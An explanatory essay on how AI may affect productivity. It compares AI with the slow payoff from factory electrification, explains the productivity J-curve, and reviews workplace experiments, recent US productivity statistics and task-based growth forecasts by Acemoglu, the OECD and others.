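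Most of the productivity gain came from unit drive and the new layouts. Fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so a 25% saving on coal cut total costs by less than 1%. By 1901, manufacturers often reported that electric driving had raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those who had bought motors may have been inclined to report good results, but the national figures also suggest that the gains were large and late. The table uses Devine's data for US manufacturing, with productivity in 1899 set to 100.

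| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Electric motors supplied more than half of factory power by 1919, yet output per hour had grown no faster in the 1910s than in the decade before. In the 1920s it rose by 72%. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling since at least 1879, also recovered. These older data probably exaggerate the jump, as revisions by Bakker and colleagues suggest.

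David points out that some of this delay follows from algebra. A cost-saving technology adds most to TFP growth only after it has passed 50% adoption. Suppose a new method halves costs and follows the usual S-shaped curve, spreading slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The number of firms switching each year peaks at the halfway point. By then average costs have already fallen by a quarter, so each further switch saves a larger percentage of the remaining costs. The boost to productivity growth peaks when about 59% of production has switched.

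Factories also had to wait for other industries. Machine tools came with pulleys for belts, and as late as 1928 a textbook described building motors into them as only a "trend". Unit drive was expensive because each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load, which could require five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Cheap power was scarce too. Factories bought electricity from utilities for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919, and generated the rest themselves. They therefore spent some of the roughly forty years between the first factory motor and the boom of the 1920s waiting for equipment and power stations, and managers could have done little to shorten that wait.

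The parallel between computers and electric motors was closer than many of David's critics assumed. Computers provided 4.9% of the services that US firms got from their equipment in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. Electric motors supplied about 5% of factory power in 1899 and 11% in 1904. Solow was judging computers at about the stage electricity had reached in the early 1900s. Productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, but David warned against treating the parallel as a forecast. He thought there was "nothing foreordained" about how a technology spreads.

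### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts the statistics. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that official figures understate productivity growth when a general-purpose technology first arrives and overstate it later. They attribute this to the large complementary investment such a technology needs, much of which creates intangible capital that statisticians don't count.

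In his Economic Innovation Group essay, Syverson compares a firm paying employees to put up an office building with one paying them to redesign the organisation around AI. Statisticians count the building as output. For the redesign they count the cost but no output, although it will be useful for years, so measured productivity falls below its true level. Once the new organisation is in use, it helps to produce goods and services but is not counted among the firm's inputs, so its contribution looks like a rise in TFP. On a graph, measured productivity dips and later climbs in the shape of a J.

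An accounting firm might have 100 employees, who each complete 100 tax returns a year. For two years, ten of them stop preparing returns and redesign the firm's work around AI, which costs the firm 1,000 returns a year. Suppose the new system is worth the 2,000 returns it cost. To justify the investment, it has to earn a return like any other capital, say 20% of its cost each year, or 400 tax returns. In the third year all 100 employees prepare returns, and with the new system they complete 11,000.

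| Year | Returns completed | Redesign work, valued in returns | Measured TFP | TFP with everything counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 11,000 | 0 | 110 | 106 |

Measured TFP falls by 10% and then jumps by 22%, while true TFP stays flat for two years and then rises by 6%. Of the 1,000 extra returns in the third year, 400 are the normal earnings of capital the firm built earlier, and only 600 are a gain in efficiency.

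The later overstatement applies to the level of TFP, not of labour productivity. Each employee does complete 110 returns in year 3, but growth in labour productivity looks too fast that year because the year 2 figure was too low.

In a whole economy, firms reach these stages at different times and the errors partly cancel out. The net error is roughly:

missed TFP growth = (uncounted investment as a share of output × its growth) − (uncounted capital's share of income × its growth)

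Suppose firms' uncounted spending on AI equals 2% of output and is growing by 20% a year, while the capital it has created earns 1% of income and is growing by 15%. Official figures then understate growth in total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.25 percentage points a year (0.40 − 0.15). Later, the spending might be 4% of output but growing by only 2% a year, while the capital earns 5% of income and grows by 8%. Official figures would then overstate TFP growth by 0.32 points a year (0.08 − 0.40 = −0.32).

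After adjusting for the intangible capital that went with computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed. If that gap had built up evenly over the 30 years after Solow's remark, official figures would have understated annual growth by about half a percentage point. The gap remained 46 years after Intel's first microprocessor, so the later overstatement of growth had not offset the earlier understatement.

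The estimate relies on share prices because nobody can observe intangible capital directly. If investors value firms with a lot of computer capital at far more than their measured assets are worth, the method attributes much of the difference to intangible capital. But shares can also be expensive because a firm faces little competition or investors are too optimistic. The same method could therefore greatly overestimate the intangible capital of AI companies during a stock market boom.

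### How fast AI could spread

A factory owner who wanted to use electricity in 1900 had to buy motors, wire the building and often generate the power. An accountant today can try AI on a laptop and internet connection the firm already has, and can give it instructions in ordinary English. AI therefore avoids much of the wait for equipment that slowed the adoption of electricity.

AI can also help organisations adopt it. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and provided engineers for free, because customers didn't know how to use electricity well. An AI agent can do some of the equivalent work for AI, such as writing the software that connects a model to a company's records. McKinsey's survey found that some organisations already use AI to build software instead of buying it.

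History offers some support for expecting a shorter delay with AI. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, notes that the gains from computing came much faster than those from steam, and infers that AI's gains will come faster still, though they may not be spectacular. About 60 years passed between Watt's patent and the first substantial gains from steam, about 40 between the first factory motor and the boom of the 1920s, and about 25 between the microprocessor and the boom of the late 1990s. But this trend depends on the starting dates. Firms could buy computers in the early 1950s, and counting from then, computing took as long as electricity to produce a boom.

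Falling prices are weak evidence that a technology's gains will arrive quickly. The economist Jack Triplett objected to David's comparison of computers with electricity because computers had become cheaper much faster. David replied that the pace of change depends mostly on how hard it is to alter the rest of the production system. Similarly, a cheaper AI model does little to shorten the time an insurer needs to retrain its staff.

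AI also needs new infrastructure, even if its users don't have to build it. Sytsma cites a projection that data centres' electricity use will more than double by 2030, to the amount Japan uses today, and warns that slow construction of power plants and transmission lines could limit how quickly AI spreads.

The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the best-known case for slow diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products as separate processes. Methods can improve within months, but adoption depends on how quickly people and institutions change. One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds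 of cases and gave many false alarms. Such failures make hospitals and regulators cautious, and better average performance may not be enough to reassure them.

Regulation can delay a product's release, and liability reduces the time it saves once people use it. A doctor who is legally responsible for a diagnosis has to check the AI's suggestion. If a diagnosis takes 20 minutes without AI and checking the suggestion takes 15, AI can save at most five minutes. Changing who is responsible would save more time, but that requires new rules, new insurance and probably some court cases. Firms then have to reorganise their work around the new division of responsibility.

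In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with Rishi Bommasani, call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Redesigning a company is very open-ended, which limits how much of the work AI can take over.

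The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they have different stages of adoption in mind. Supporters of fast diffusion are right that people can start using AI quickly, and nearly half of US workers already use it. But giving an employee a chatbot is like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor, because the rest of the work stays the same. Generative AI is involved in only about 6% of working hours, far below the level at which, by David's algebra, its effect would be largest.

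The main disagreement is about how long reorganisation will take. New firms are the strongest reason to think it could be quick. A company that starts with AI has no old procedures to replace, just as the owner of a new factory could plan it around unit drive, with a separate electric motor for each machine. This should matter most in industries such as software, where a new firm can win customers quickly and needs little permission to operate. New firms will make less difference in hospitals, schools and banking, where entry is slow and they face the same rules as existing ones. AI will therefore probably take less than electricity's forty years to raise productivity, but a delay of a decade or more would not be surprising in the regulated parts of the economy.

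### Telling a delayed gain from no gain

The J-curve is difficult to test because weak productivity statistics can mean either that gains are coming or that there are none. Suppose the accounting firm's redesign fails, and in the third year the firm completes 10,000 returns, as it did before. The measured drop in the first two years was then real, because ten people spent those years on something worthless. But until the third year, the firm's accounts would look the same as if the redesign were about to succeed.

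Syverson is right that slow growth in the official figures doesn't prove AI is having no effect, but it isn't evidence of a hidden gain either. In the 1950s, supporters of nuclear power promised electricity "too cheap to meter". Twenty years later, an optimist could have said that the economy was still adjusting, but electricity never became that cheap. David himself accepted that firms might put resources into "blind alleys" and later abandon them.

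Sytsma compares US growth in the 2010s with growth since 2023 and finds that the largest increase was in capital deepening, whose contribution rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, while TFP improved only modestly. Heavy investment would look like this at first whether or not it later raised TFP.

Statisticians could measure the missing investment directly by asking firms how many hours their staff spend on training, redesigning procedures and building software for internal use. Uncounted investment has to rise by about 1% of output in a year to hide one percentage point of that year's growth. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the United States, that is an extra $300 billion. Hiding a point a year for five years would take about $1.5 trillion of uncounted investment in the fifth year, equivalent to the full-time work of ten million people at $150,000 each. If surveys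 found only a tenth of that, the J-curve effect would be too small to hide a boom.

Comparing firms would help to show whether the investment works, because national productivity figures can stay flat for years as new firms enter the dip and earlier ones leave it. Researchers could group firms by the year they reorganised. If the J-curve is right, the earliest group should dip first, recover first and end up ahead of similar firms that bought the same AI tools but kept their old procedures. If the early group spends several years reorganising and never pulls ahead, the money was probably wasted. The comparison would be most convincing where output is easy to count, such as insurance claims settled or parcels delivered, and where something other than good management determined which firms reorganised first.

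The forecast also needs a date. Some economists believe the United States has already reached the upward part of the curve, while Syverson thinks it is too early to say where AI is on it. Almost any result over the next few years would fit either view. A supporter could make the theory testable by predicting, for example, that firms that reorganised in 2025 will have higher TFP by 2030 than comparable firms, even after counting the capital they built.

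## What workplace studies and national statistics show so far

AI saves many workers time, but little of that saving has shown up in their firms' productivity so far. US productivity growth has picked up since 2022, and economists disagree about how much of the increase is due to AI. The gain shrinks at each step from the task to the firm to the nation. A 20% gain on one task can become a 1% gain for a firm, which is hard to detect in national figures.

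### Experiments on single tasks

Controlled studies usually find productivity gains of 20 to 60%, and most experiments in real workplaces find 15 to 30%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI's abilities and risks. A few studies fall well outside these ranges.

Controlled studies may find larger gains partly because of the tasks they use. In one study, programmers with an AI assistant took 56% less time to write a simple web server. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out that this task suited AI unusually well. The programmers could see the automatic tests their code had to pass, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), laboratory trials are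 good at isolating the effect of a tool, while workplace trials are better at showing how people really use it.

The best-known workplace study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), covers 5,172 customer support agents at a large American software company that introduced an assistant to suggest replies during live chats. The assistant ran on an early GPT model, and most of the agents who got it started in the autumn of 2020 or the following winter, about two years before ChatGPT came out. The company could train only a few people at a time, so members of the same team started on different dates. This let the researchers compare agents who had the assistant with colleagues who didn't have it yet.

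With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour. The raw increase was larger, from 2.0 to 2.5 an hour, but it does not account for other changes, such as the experience agents gained in the meantime. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%. Agents with two months of experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months of experience and no assistant. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents also kept some of the gain when the assistant broke down, which suggests that they had learned from using it.

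This is good evidence that AI can raise output per hour in a real job, although support work suits AI well. Companies keep records of millions of chats, so a model can learn from what the best agents write. The study also covers only one firm, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they didn't design it to measure effects on total employment or wages.

Becker and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result with expert programmers. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the open-source projects in the trial. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI on each one. The trial ran from February to June 2025, and the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor, a code editor with AI built in.

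In METR's study, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning researchers whom METR asked for forecasts predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively. The result may not apply to most programmers, since the projects had strict standards and these developers already knew them very well, which left an AI assistant with less to offer.

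The developers' mistake about their own speed matters for other research too, because much of the evidence on AI and productivity comes from asking people. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that technical workers thought AI had made them about three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

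METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original developers now took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

These figures are probably too low, according to METR (2026). Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put people off. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks and people that AI helps most. The two trials suggest that AI went from slowing these developers down to speeding them up in less than a year, but they don't show by how much. This kind of research will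 get harder as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. METR's second trial tested tools from late 2025, and scores on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects, have risen sharply since then. Published experiments therefore probably understate what current models can do on a single task. They are more useful for showing why the gains shrink afterwards, since many of the reasons don't depend much on model quality.

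### From a task to a whole job

An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, shows how much of the time saved on one task can disappear within the job as a whole. For four weeks in January and February 2024, the company gave 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired support agents an assistant, built on its Qwen models, that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found that agents with access took 7.9% less time to identify the problem, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter overall.

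One reason is that agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that going from never using them to always using them would cut the time to identify a problem by 27.6%, but the length of the whole chat by only 4.1%. Identifying the problem took an average of 36 seconds in a chat of nearly eight minutes, so removing that stage would have saved less than 8%. For more than four minutes of each chat, the agent was waiting for the customer to reply. Agents sometimes also had to contact the seller before they could agree to a solution.

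This helps explain why the gain was much smaller than at the American software company. Chats there lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time working out what was wrong, so an AI assistant had far more work to speed up.

The assistant's effect on service quality at Alibaba varied by agent. On average, customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Agents who already had the best ratings did worse with the assistant, although measuring only speed would have shown an improvement. Their ratings fell and more of their customers came back, possibly because the suggestions disrupted the way they handled several chats at once.

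### From jobs to firms

An hour saved by one employee raises a firm's output only if the rest of the firm can make use of it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers got more done with AI, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than their output.

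A hypothetical team of ten has eight people writing software and two checking it, all fully occupied. AI lets each writer produce 25% more. At first the team releases nothing extra, because the two checkers can't keep up. If the team moves some of the writers' time to checking, its output rises by 19%. But if AI-written code takes 50% longer to check, the gain is only 6%, even after the team has reorganised.

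Surveys of whole firms have found small effects. Yotzov and colleagues questioned nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of their paper, 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had made no difference to labour productivity over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year.

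The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. American executives expected 2.3%, or nearly 0.8 percentage points a year, which is close to a productivity boom. Their employees expected 0.9%.

Executives' estimates of AI's effect on productivity may be inaccurate. METR's developers misjudged their own speed, and a chief executive has to judge the work of hundreds of people. Executives could easily overlook a gain of 1% or attribute it to a good year. The three-year window also began around when ChatGPT came out, when hardly any firms were using generative AI, so the effect in the latest year could be well above the average. But if AI had already raised productivity by 5% or 10% in many firms, their executives would probably have noticed.

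Researchers in Denmark can check such reports against government records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked those records to surveys from late 2023 and 2024. The surveys covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI could affect. The workers saved an average of 3% of their time. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, the March 2026 version of the study, reports that most employers in these occupations had by then introduced chatbots in some form, and that many workers had new tasks that involved AI. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, there was no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the data rule out effects larger than 2%.

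That finding is weaker evidence about productivity than about wages, because neither pay nor hours measures output. A nurse who saves an hour on paperwork and spends it with patients works the same hours, usually for the same pay, and gets more done. If she spends the hour waiting for the next shift to start, her day is easier but she gets no more done. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the Danish records.

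In his Economic Innovation Group essay, Syverson cites the Danish study, the executive survey and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a US Census Bureau paper by Bonney and colleagues, as early studies that find little effect on employment. The Census Bureau paper also finds that most firms that use AI do so in only a few parts of the business, which helps explain why effects on whole firms are small.

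Some of a firm's gains are not gains for the country. If a travel agency uses AI to write better adverts and takes customers from a rival, its sales per employee rise and the rival's fall, but national output may not change. But national figures include gains that a survey of existing firms can miss, such as when a new company that relies heavily on AI replaces an older one.

### The latest national figures

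US productivity is growing quickly, although the official figures have been revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and by 2.1% over the year (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). On 8 December, it raised these figures to 4.9% and 2.4%. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) links the revision to an increase in estimated GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. In manufacturing, however, productivity fell at an annual rate of 0.5%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026* (2026).

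The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. Output per hour rose by about 1.2% during the quarter itself, and the annual rate is what growth would be if that pace continued for a whole year. One good quarter is weak evidence of the trend, and the Bureau put growth over the year to that quarter at only 1.9%.

The table shows how much estimates can change in a few months. The figures for the end of 2025 are official ones that the trade publication Used Car News reprinted in *Productivity Jumped in Q4* and *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

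| Quarter | First estimate (annual rate) | Later estimate (annual rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

Revisions to the longer trend matter more. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 but left output unchanged, which means productivity was higher than first reported. The revision raised estimated average productivity growth in the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That increase is more than a quarter of the 0.7-point acceleration since the 2010s that economists are trying to explain.

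Employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters, while output grew fast. This pattern is consistent with AI letting firms produce more without hiring, but it also occurs when demand rises faster than firms can recruit. In that case, the productivity gain fades once hiring catches up.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who developed the J-curve, thinks that AI's gains are now arriving. The March revision supports his view because it showed that firms produced the same amount with less labour than earlier figures had suggested. The timing is also plausible, at least for the past two years, because firms have been adopting AI quickly.

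The timing makes it harder to credit AI with starting the acceleration. Syverson dates it to the middle of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, when spending on AI was still small compared with the economy. He suggests another possible cause is that Americans started more businesses and changed jobs more often during the pandemic, which can move people from less productive firms to more productive ones. Syverson doesn't rule out AI as a reason growth has stayed high since then, and he considers it a more likely cause the longer the acceleration lasts.

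Research at the San Francisco Fed gives less support for an underlying gain, since its model gave only a 21% chance of a high-growth spell when it used total factor productivity (TFP).

About 6% of US working hours involved generative AI in May 2026. If AI raised output in those hours by 15 to 30%, as in most workplace experiments, output per hour in the whole economy was 0.9 to 1.8% higher than it would have been without AI. Since the middle of 2022, US productivity has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than in the 2010s, which adds up to about 3%. By this rough calculation, AI could explain 30 to 60% of the acceleration.

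That range assumes that the whole gain on each task reaches the national figures, and the evidence from Alibaba and Faros suggests that much of it doesn't. If only a third did, AI would explain 10 to 20% of the acceleration. The estimate could instead be too low, because workers in 2026 have better models than the experiments used, and because AI use is more common at firms that pay well, where an hour of work tends to produce more. Even so, current use is too limited for AI to be the main cause of the acceleration unless it makes people far more productive than most experiments have found.

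### Comparing industries

If AI is already raising productivity, the sectors that use it most should have improved most. Syverson tested this for the United States. He calculated each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying the sector's own productivity growth by its share of all hours worked. He then compared the change in that contribution between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the share of the sector's firms that used AI in 2025, giving more weight to firms with more employees.

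Productivity improved more in sectors that used more AI, but the link is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, because its productivity accelerated sharply even though few retailers use AI. The link is more than twice as strong without retail, but Syverson admits that leaving it out means "treading on thin statistical ice".

Another problem with his comparison is that about half of the 2019–25 period came before ChatGPT. The shift to remote work during the pandemic could have helped the same sectors, since information, finance and professional services use the most AI and are also where people could most easily work from home.

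Sandra Batten, an economist at the Bank of England, ran a similar test for Britain with better dates. Her paper, *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, compares 2010–19 with 2023–25, leaving out the pandemic and starting the later period after ChatGPT's release. Industries where more firms used AI again tended to improve more. If there were no link, chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about once in 15 tries. Differences in AI use accounted for only about 10% of the variation between industries, and Batten stresses that the result is a correlation.

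The clearest improvement in Britain's productivity growth came from the industries that supply AI. Computer programming and consultancy added 0.10 percentage points a year to national productivity growth in 2023–25, up from 0.01 points in 2010–19. Information services, which include cloud computing, added 0.06 points after reducing growth in the earlier period. Among the industries that use AI, office administration and business services went from reducing growth to raising it, but finance reduced growth in 2023–25 even though it is large and uses AI heavily.

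Batten sees a parallel with the US computer boom, when productivity rose first among the companies that made the technology and later among those that used it. The British figures fit the first stage of that pattern. But they cover all programming and cloud services, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from AI. The estimate by Bontadini and colleagues that software drove half of recent US growth doesn't separate AI from other software either.

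The British and American results point in the same direction, which makes it less likely that both are due to chance. But both could share a flaw, because industries that are doing well can afford to experiment with AI, so high productivity growth may lead to AI use as well as result from it. A better test would be whether AI adoption at the start of the period predicts later productivity growth, though few firms had adopted generative AI by then.

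### Building data centres

AI can also raise GDP before anyone does useful work with it, because building data centres counts as output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that this construction has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for what is set to be one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, because most of the money goes on imports. GDP includes only what a country produces itself, so a $10 billion data centre with $7 billion of imported equipment adds $3 billion.

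Share prices have risen along with the investment, and people who feel richer tend to spend more. Furman estimates that the investment and the extra spending have together raised GDP by about 0.6%. He treats gains from using AI separately and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

A rise in GDP is also different from a rise in productivity. Builders who put up a data centre add to both output and hours worked, so output per hour rises only if they produce more per hour than they would have on another project. Once the centre opens, it can produce a great deal of computing with very few staff. This raises labour productivity, but growth accounting attributes most of the gain to the added capital.

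Extra spending by shareholders can also raise measured productivity. When a restaurant fills up, the same waiters serve more meals an hour, so their productivity rises even though nobody has found a better way to run a restaurant. The gain disappears when business slows. The San Francisco Fed's TFP series is meant to remove such changes, which may be one reason it looks weaker than labour productivity. If share prices fell sharply, some of the recent growth in labour productivity could reverse, even if firms kept using AI just as much.

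### How large an effect the data could reveal

National statistics can rule out a very large effect from AI much sooner than they can confirm a moderate one. If AI were already adding three percentage points a year to US productivity growth, growth of 2.4% would mean that productivity was otherwise falling, which almost nobody believes.

Smaller effects get lost in the ordinary variation from year to year. Suppose that yearly growth has a standard deviation of one percentage point around its trend. The average over several years then has a margin of error of roughly

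2 × 1 ÷ √(number of years)

After four years the margin of error is one point, so the entire 0.7-point acceleration could be due to chance. Detecting a lasting rise of half a point would take about 16 years. The calculation treats the earlier trend as known exactly and ignores revisions, so the real wait could be longer.

The workplace and firm evidence gives a narrower range. The executive survey implies that AI added about 0.1 points a year to productivity growth up to the end of 2025. The calculation from working hours gives roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points a year since ChatGPT's release, if all of the gain on each task reached the national figures. Uncounted investment, as in the J-curve, could hide some of the gain. The US data available at the end of 2026 are compatible with both an effect of 0.1 points, which would hardly matter, and one of 0.5 points, which would be halfway to a productivity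 boom.

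## Forecasts of AI's effect on national productivity

Forecasts of what AI will add to yearly growth range from less than 0.1 to about 30 percentage points. Most of the low and middle forecasts use the same short formula with different inputs, so readers can see where economists disagree. The highest forecasts come from models in which AI takes over most human work.

### From one task to the whole economy

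The formula relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. To a first approximation, a cost saving in one activity raises national productivity by the saving multiplied by that activity's share of the economy. If a country spends 5% of its income on bookkeeping and AI cuts the cost by 20%, the same books now take 4% of its income. The people and computers that the other 1% used to pay for can produce something else, so total factor productivity (TFP) rises by 1%.

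The theorem is exact only when changes are small and prices reflect costs. After a large saving, bookkeeping would usually make up a smaller share of the economy, so a second 20% cut in its cost would be worth less than the first.

A task-based estimate adds up the savings on every task that AI affects:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those that firms automate × cost saving on each

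Suppose, in the style of the OECD's studies, that 30% of tasks are exposed to AI, firms automate 20% of those within ten years, and automation cuts their cost by 30%. Total factor productivity is then 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 1.8% higher after ten years, a gain of 0.18 percentage points a year.

The best-known estimate is by Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, counts only savings on labour, so his formula has a fourth term for labour's share of costs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists his inputs. AI can affect 20% of tasks, firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, the saving is 27% of labour costs, and labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of the work:

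0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

TFP would therefore rise by 0.66% in ten years, or just under 0.07 percentage points a year. In his first draft, in April 2024, Acemoglu estimated a rise of 0.71%. He thought that might be too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, such as diagnosing an unusual illness, the right decision depends on many details of the case. Allowing for these harder tasks lowered the draft's estimate to roughly 0.5%.

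Forecasts of TFP look smaller than forecasts of labour productivity because firms that become more productive also tend to buy more capital. If capital eventually grows as fast as output, then:

labour productivity growth = TFP growth ÷ labour's share of income

With labour earning 60% of income, Acemoglu's estimate implies that AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. A boom that added one percentage point a year for a decade would require total factor productivity to rise by about 6%. At the cost savings Acemoglu assumes, firms would have to automate about 42% of all tasks in ten years to achieve that, compared with the 4.6% he expects.

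### Why the estimates differ

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula two months later and got a gain ten times as large. They assumed that AI affects 60% of tasks, that half of those are profitable to automate, and that the cost saving is 40%, and they used a slightly higher labour share, 57%. Changing one input at a time raises Acemoglu's ten-year gain from 0.66% to 2.0% with their exposure figure, 1.4% with their profitability figure, and 1.0% with their cost saving. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much work AI will do rather than how much it saves on each task.

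Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD estimate AI's effect on productivity industry by industry. In a brief on their 2025 study of the G7 countries, they assume that AI makes exposed tasks 30% more productive, the average of the three most precise experimental results. Between 50% and 80% of tasks are exposed in finance, software and other knowledge-intensive services, compared with about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. The five most exposed industries make up about a quarter of the US economy but only around 15% of Japan's or Italy's. This is one reason they expect AI to add more to annual labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain (0.4 to 1.3 percentage points) than in Japan and Italy (0.2 to 0.8 points).

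Each range reflects how fast firms might adopt AI. The slow case follows the spread of electricity, the medium case follows computers and the internet, and the fast case follows mobile phones. In the United States, between 30% and 60% of firms would use AI in their core business by 2034. The medium and fast cases also assume that companies build extra software that lets AI do more.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares these forecasts with others, including an influential one from Goldman Sachs. The bank's economists estimated that two-thirds of jobs were exposed to AI to some degree and that AI could replace up to a quarter of current work. They forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years, but only once most firms had adopted it. They noted that in past cases the boom began about 20 years after the breakthrough.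 Their forecast is therefore compatible with a much lower one for the decade to 2034.

The most recent estimate in the table is from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from a research institute at the AI developer Anthropic. The paper has three scenarios, and the table shows the middle one. Arnon's figures are for the Penn Wharton Budget Model.

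| Forecast | Published | Work exposed to AI | Share of exposed work that uses AI | Saving or gain on each task | Added growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | two-thirds of jobs, to some degree | assumes widespread adoption | up to a quarter of all work replaced | 1.5 (labour productivity) |
| Acemoglu | April 2024, revised 2025 | 20% | 23% | 27% saving | 0.07 (TFP) |
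| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | 60% | 50% | 40% saving | 0.68 (TFP) |
| OECD, United States | December 2024 | varies by industry | varies by scenario | 30% saving | 0.25–0.6 (TFP), or 0.4–0.9 (labour productivity) |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD), US and UK | June 2025 | 10–80%, by industry | 30–60% of firms | 30% gain | 0.4–1.3 (labour productivity) |
| Arnon | September 2025 | 40% | 23% | 25% saving, rising to 40% | 0.15 (TFP) |
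| Korinek and colleagues, middle scenario | September 2026 | 30% | 40% | 36% saving | 0.51 (TFP, to 2030) |

Annual forecasts also depend on how quickly the gains are expected to arrive. In April 2025, economists at the International Monetary Fund applied the formula to Europe with inputs much like Acemoglu's and estimated a gain of about 0.2 percentage points a year. Their figure was higher than his largely because they expected the gains to arrive in five years instead of ten.

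Multiplying uncertain numbers also magnifies the uncertainty. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) points out that economists rarely estimate the inputs directly, especially how the gains vary across tasks or firms. If three inputs could each be 50% higher or a third lower than the best guess, the highest possible result is more than eleven times the lowest. Modest disagreements about each input can therefore produce a tenfold gap like the one between Acemoglu's forecast and that of Aghion and Bunel.

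### Which inputs are out of date

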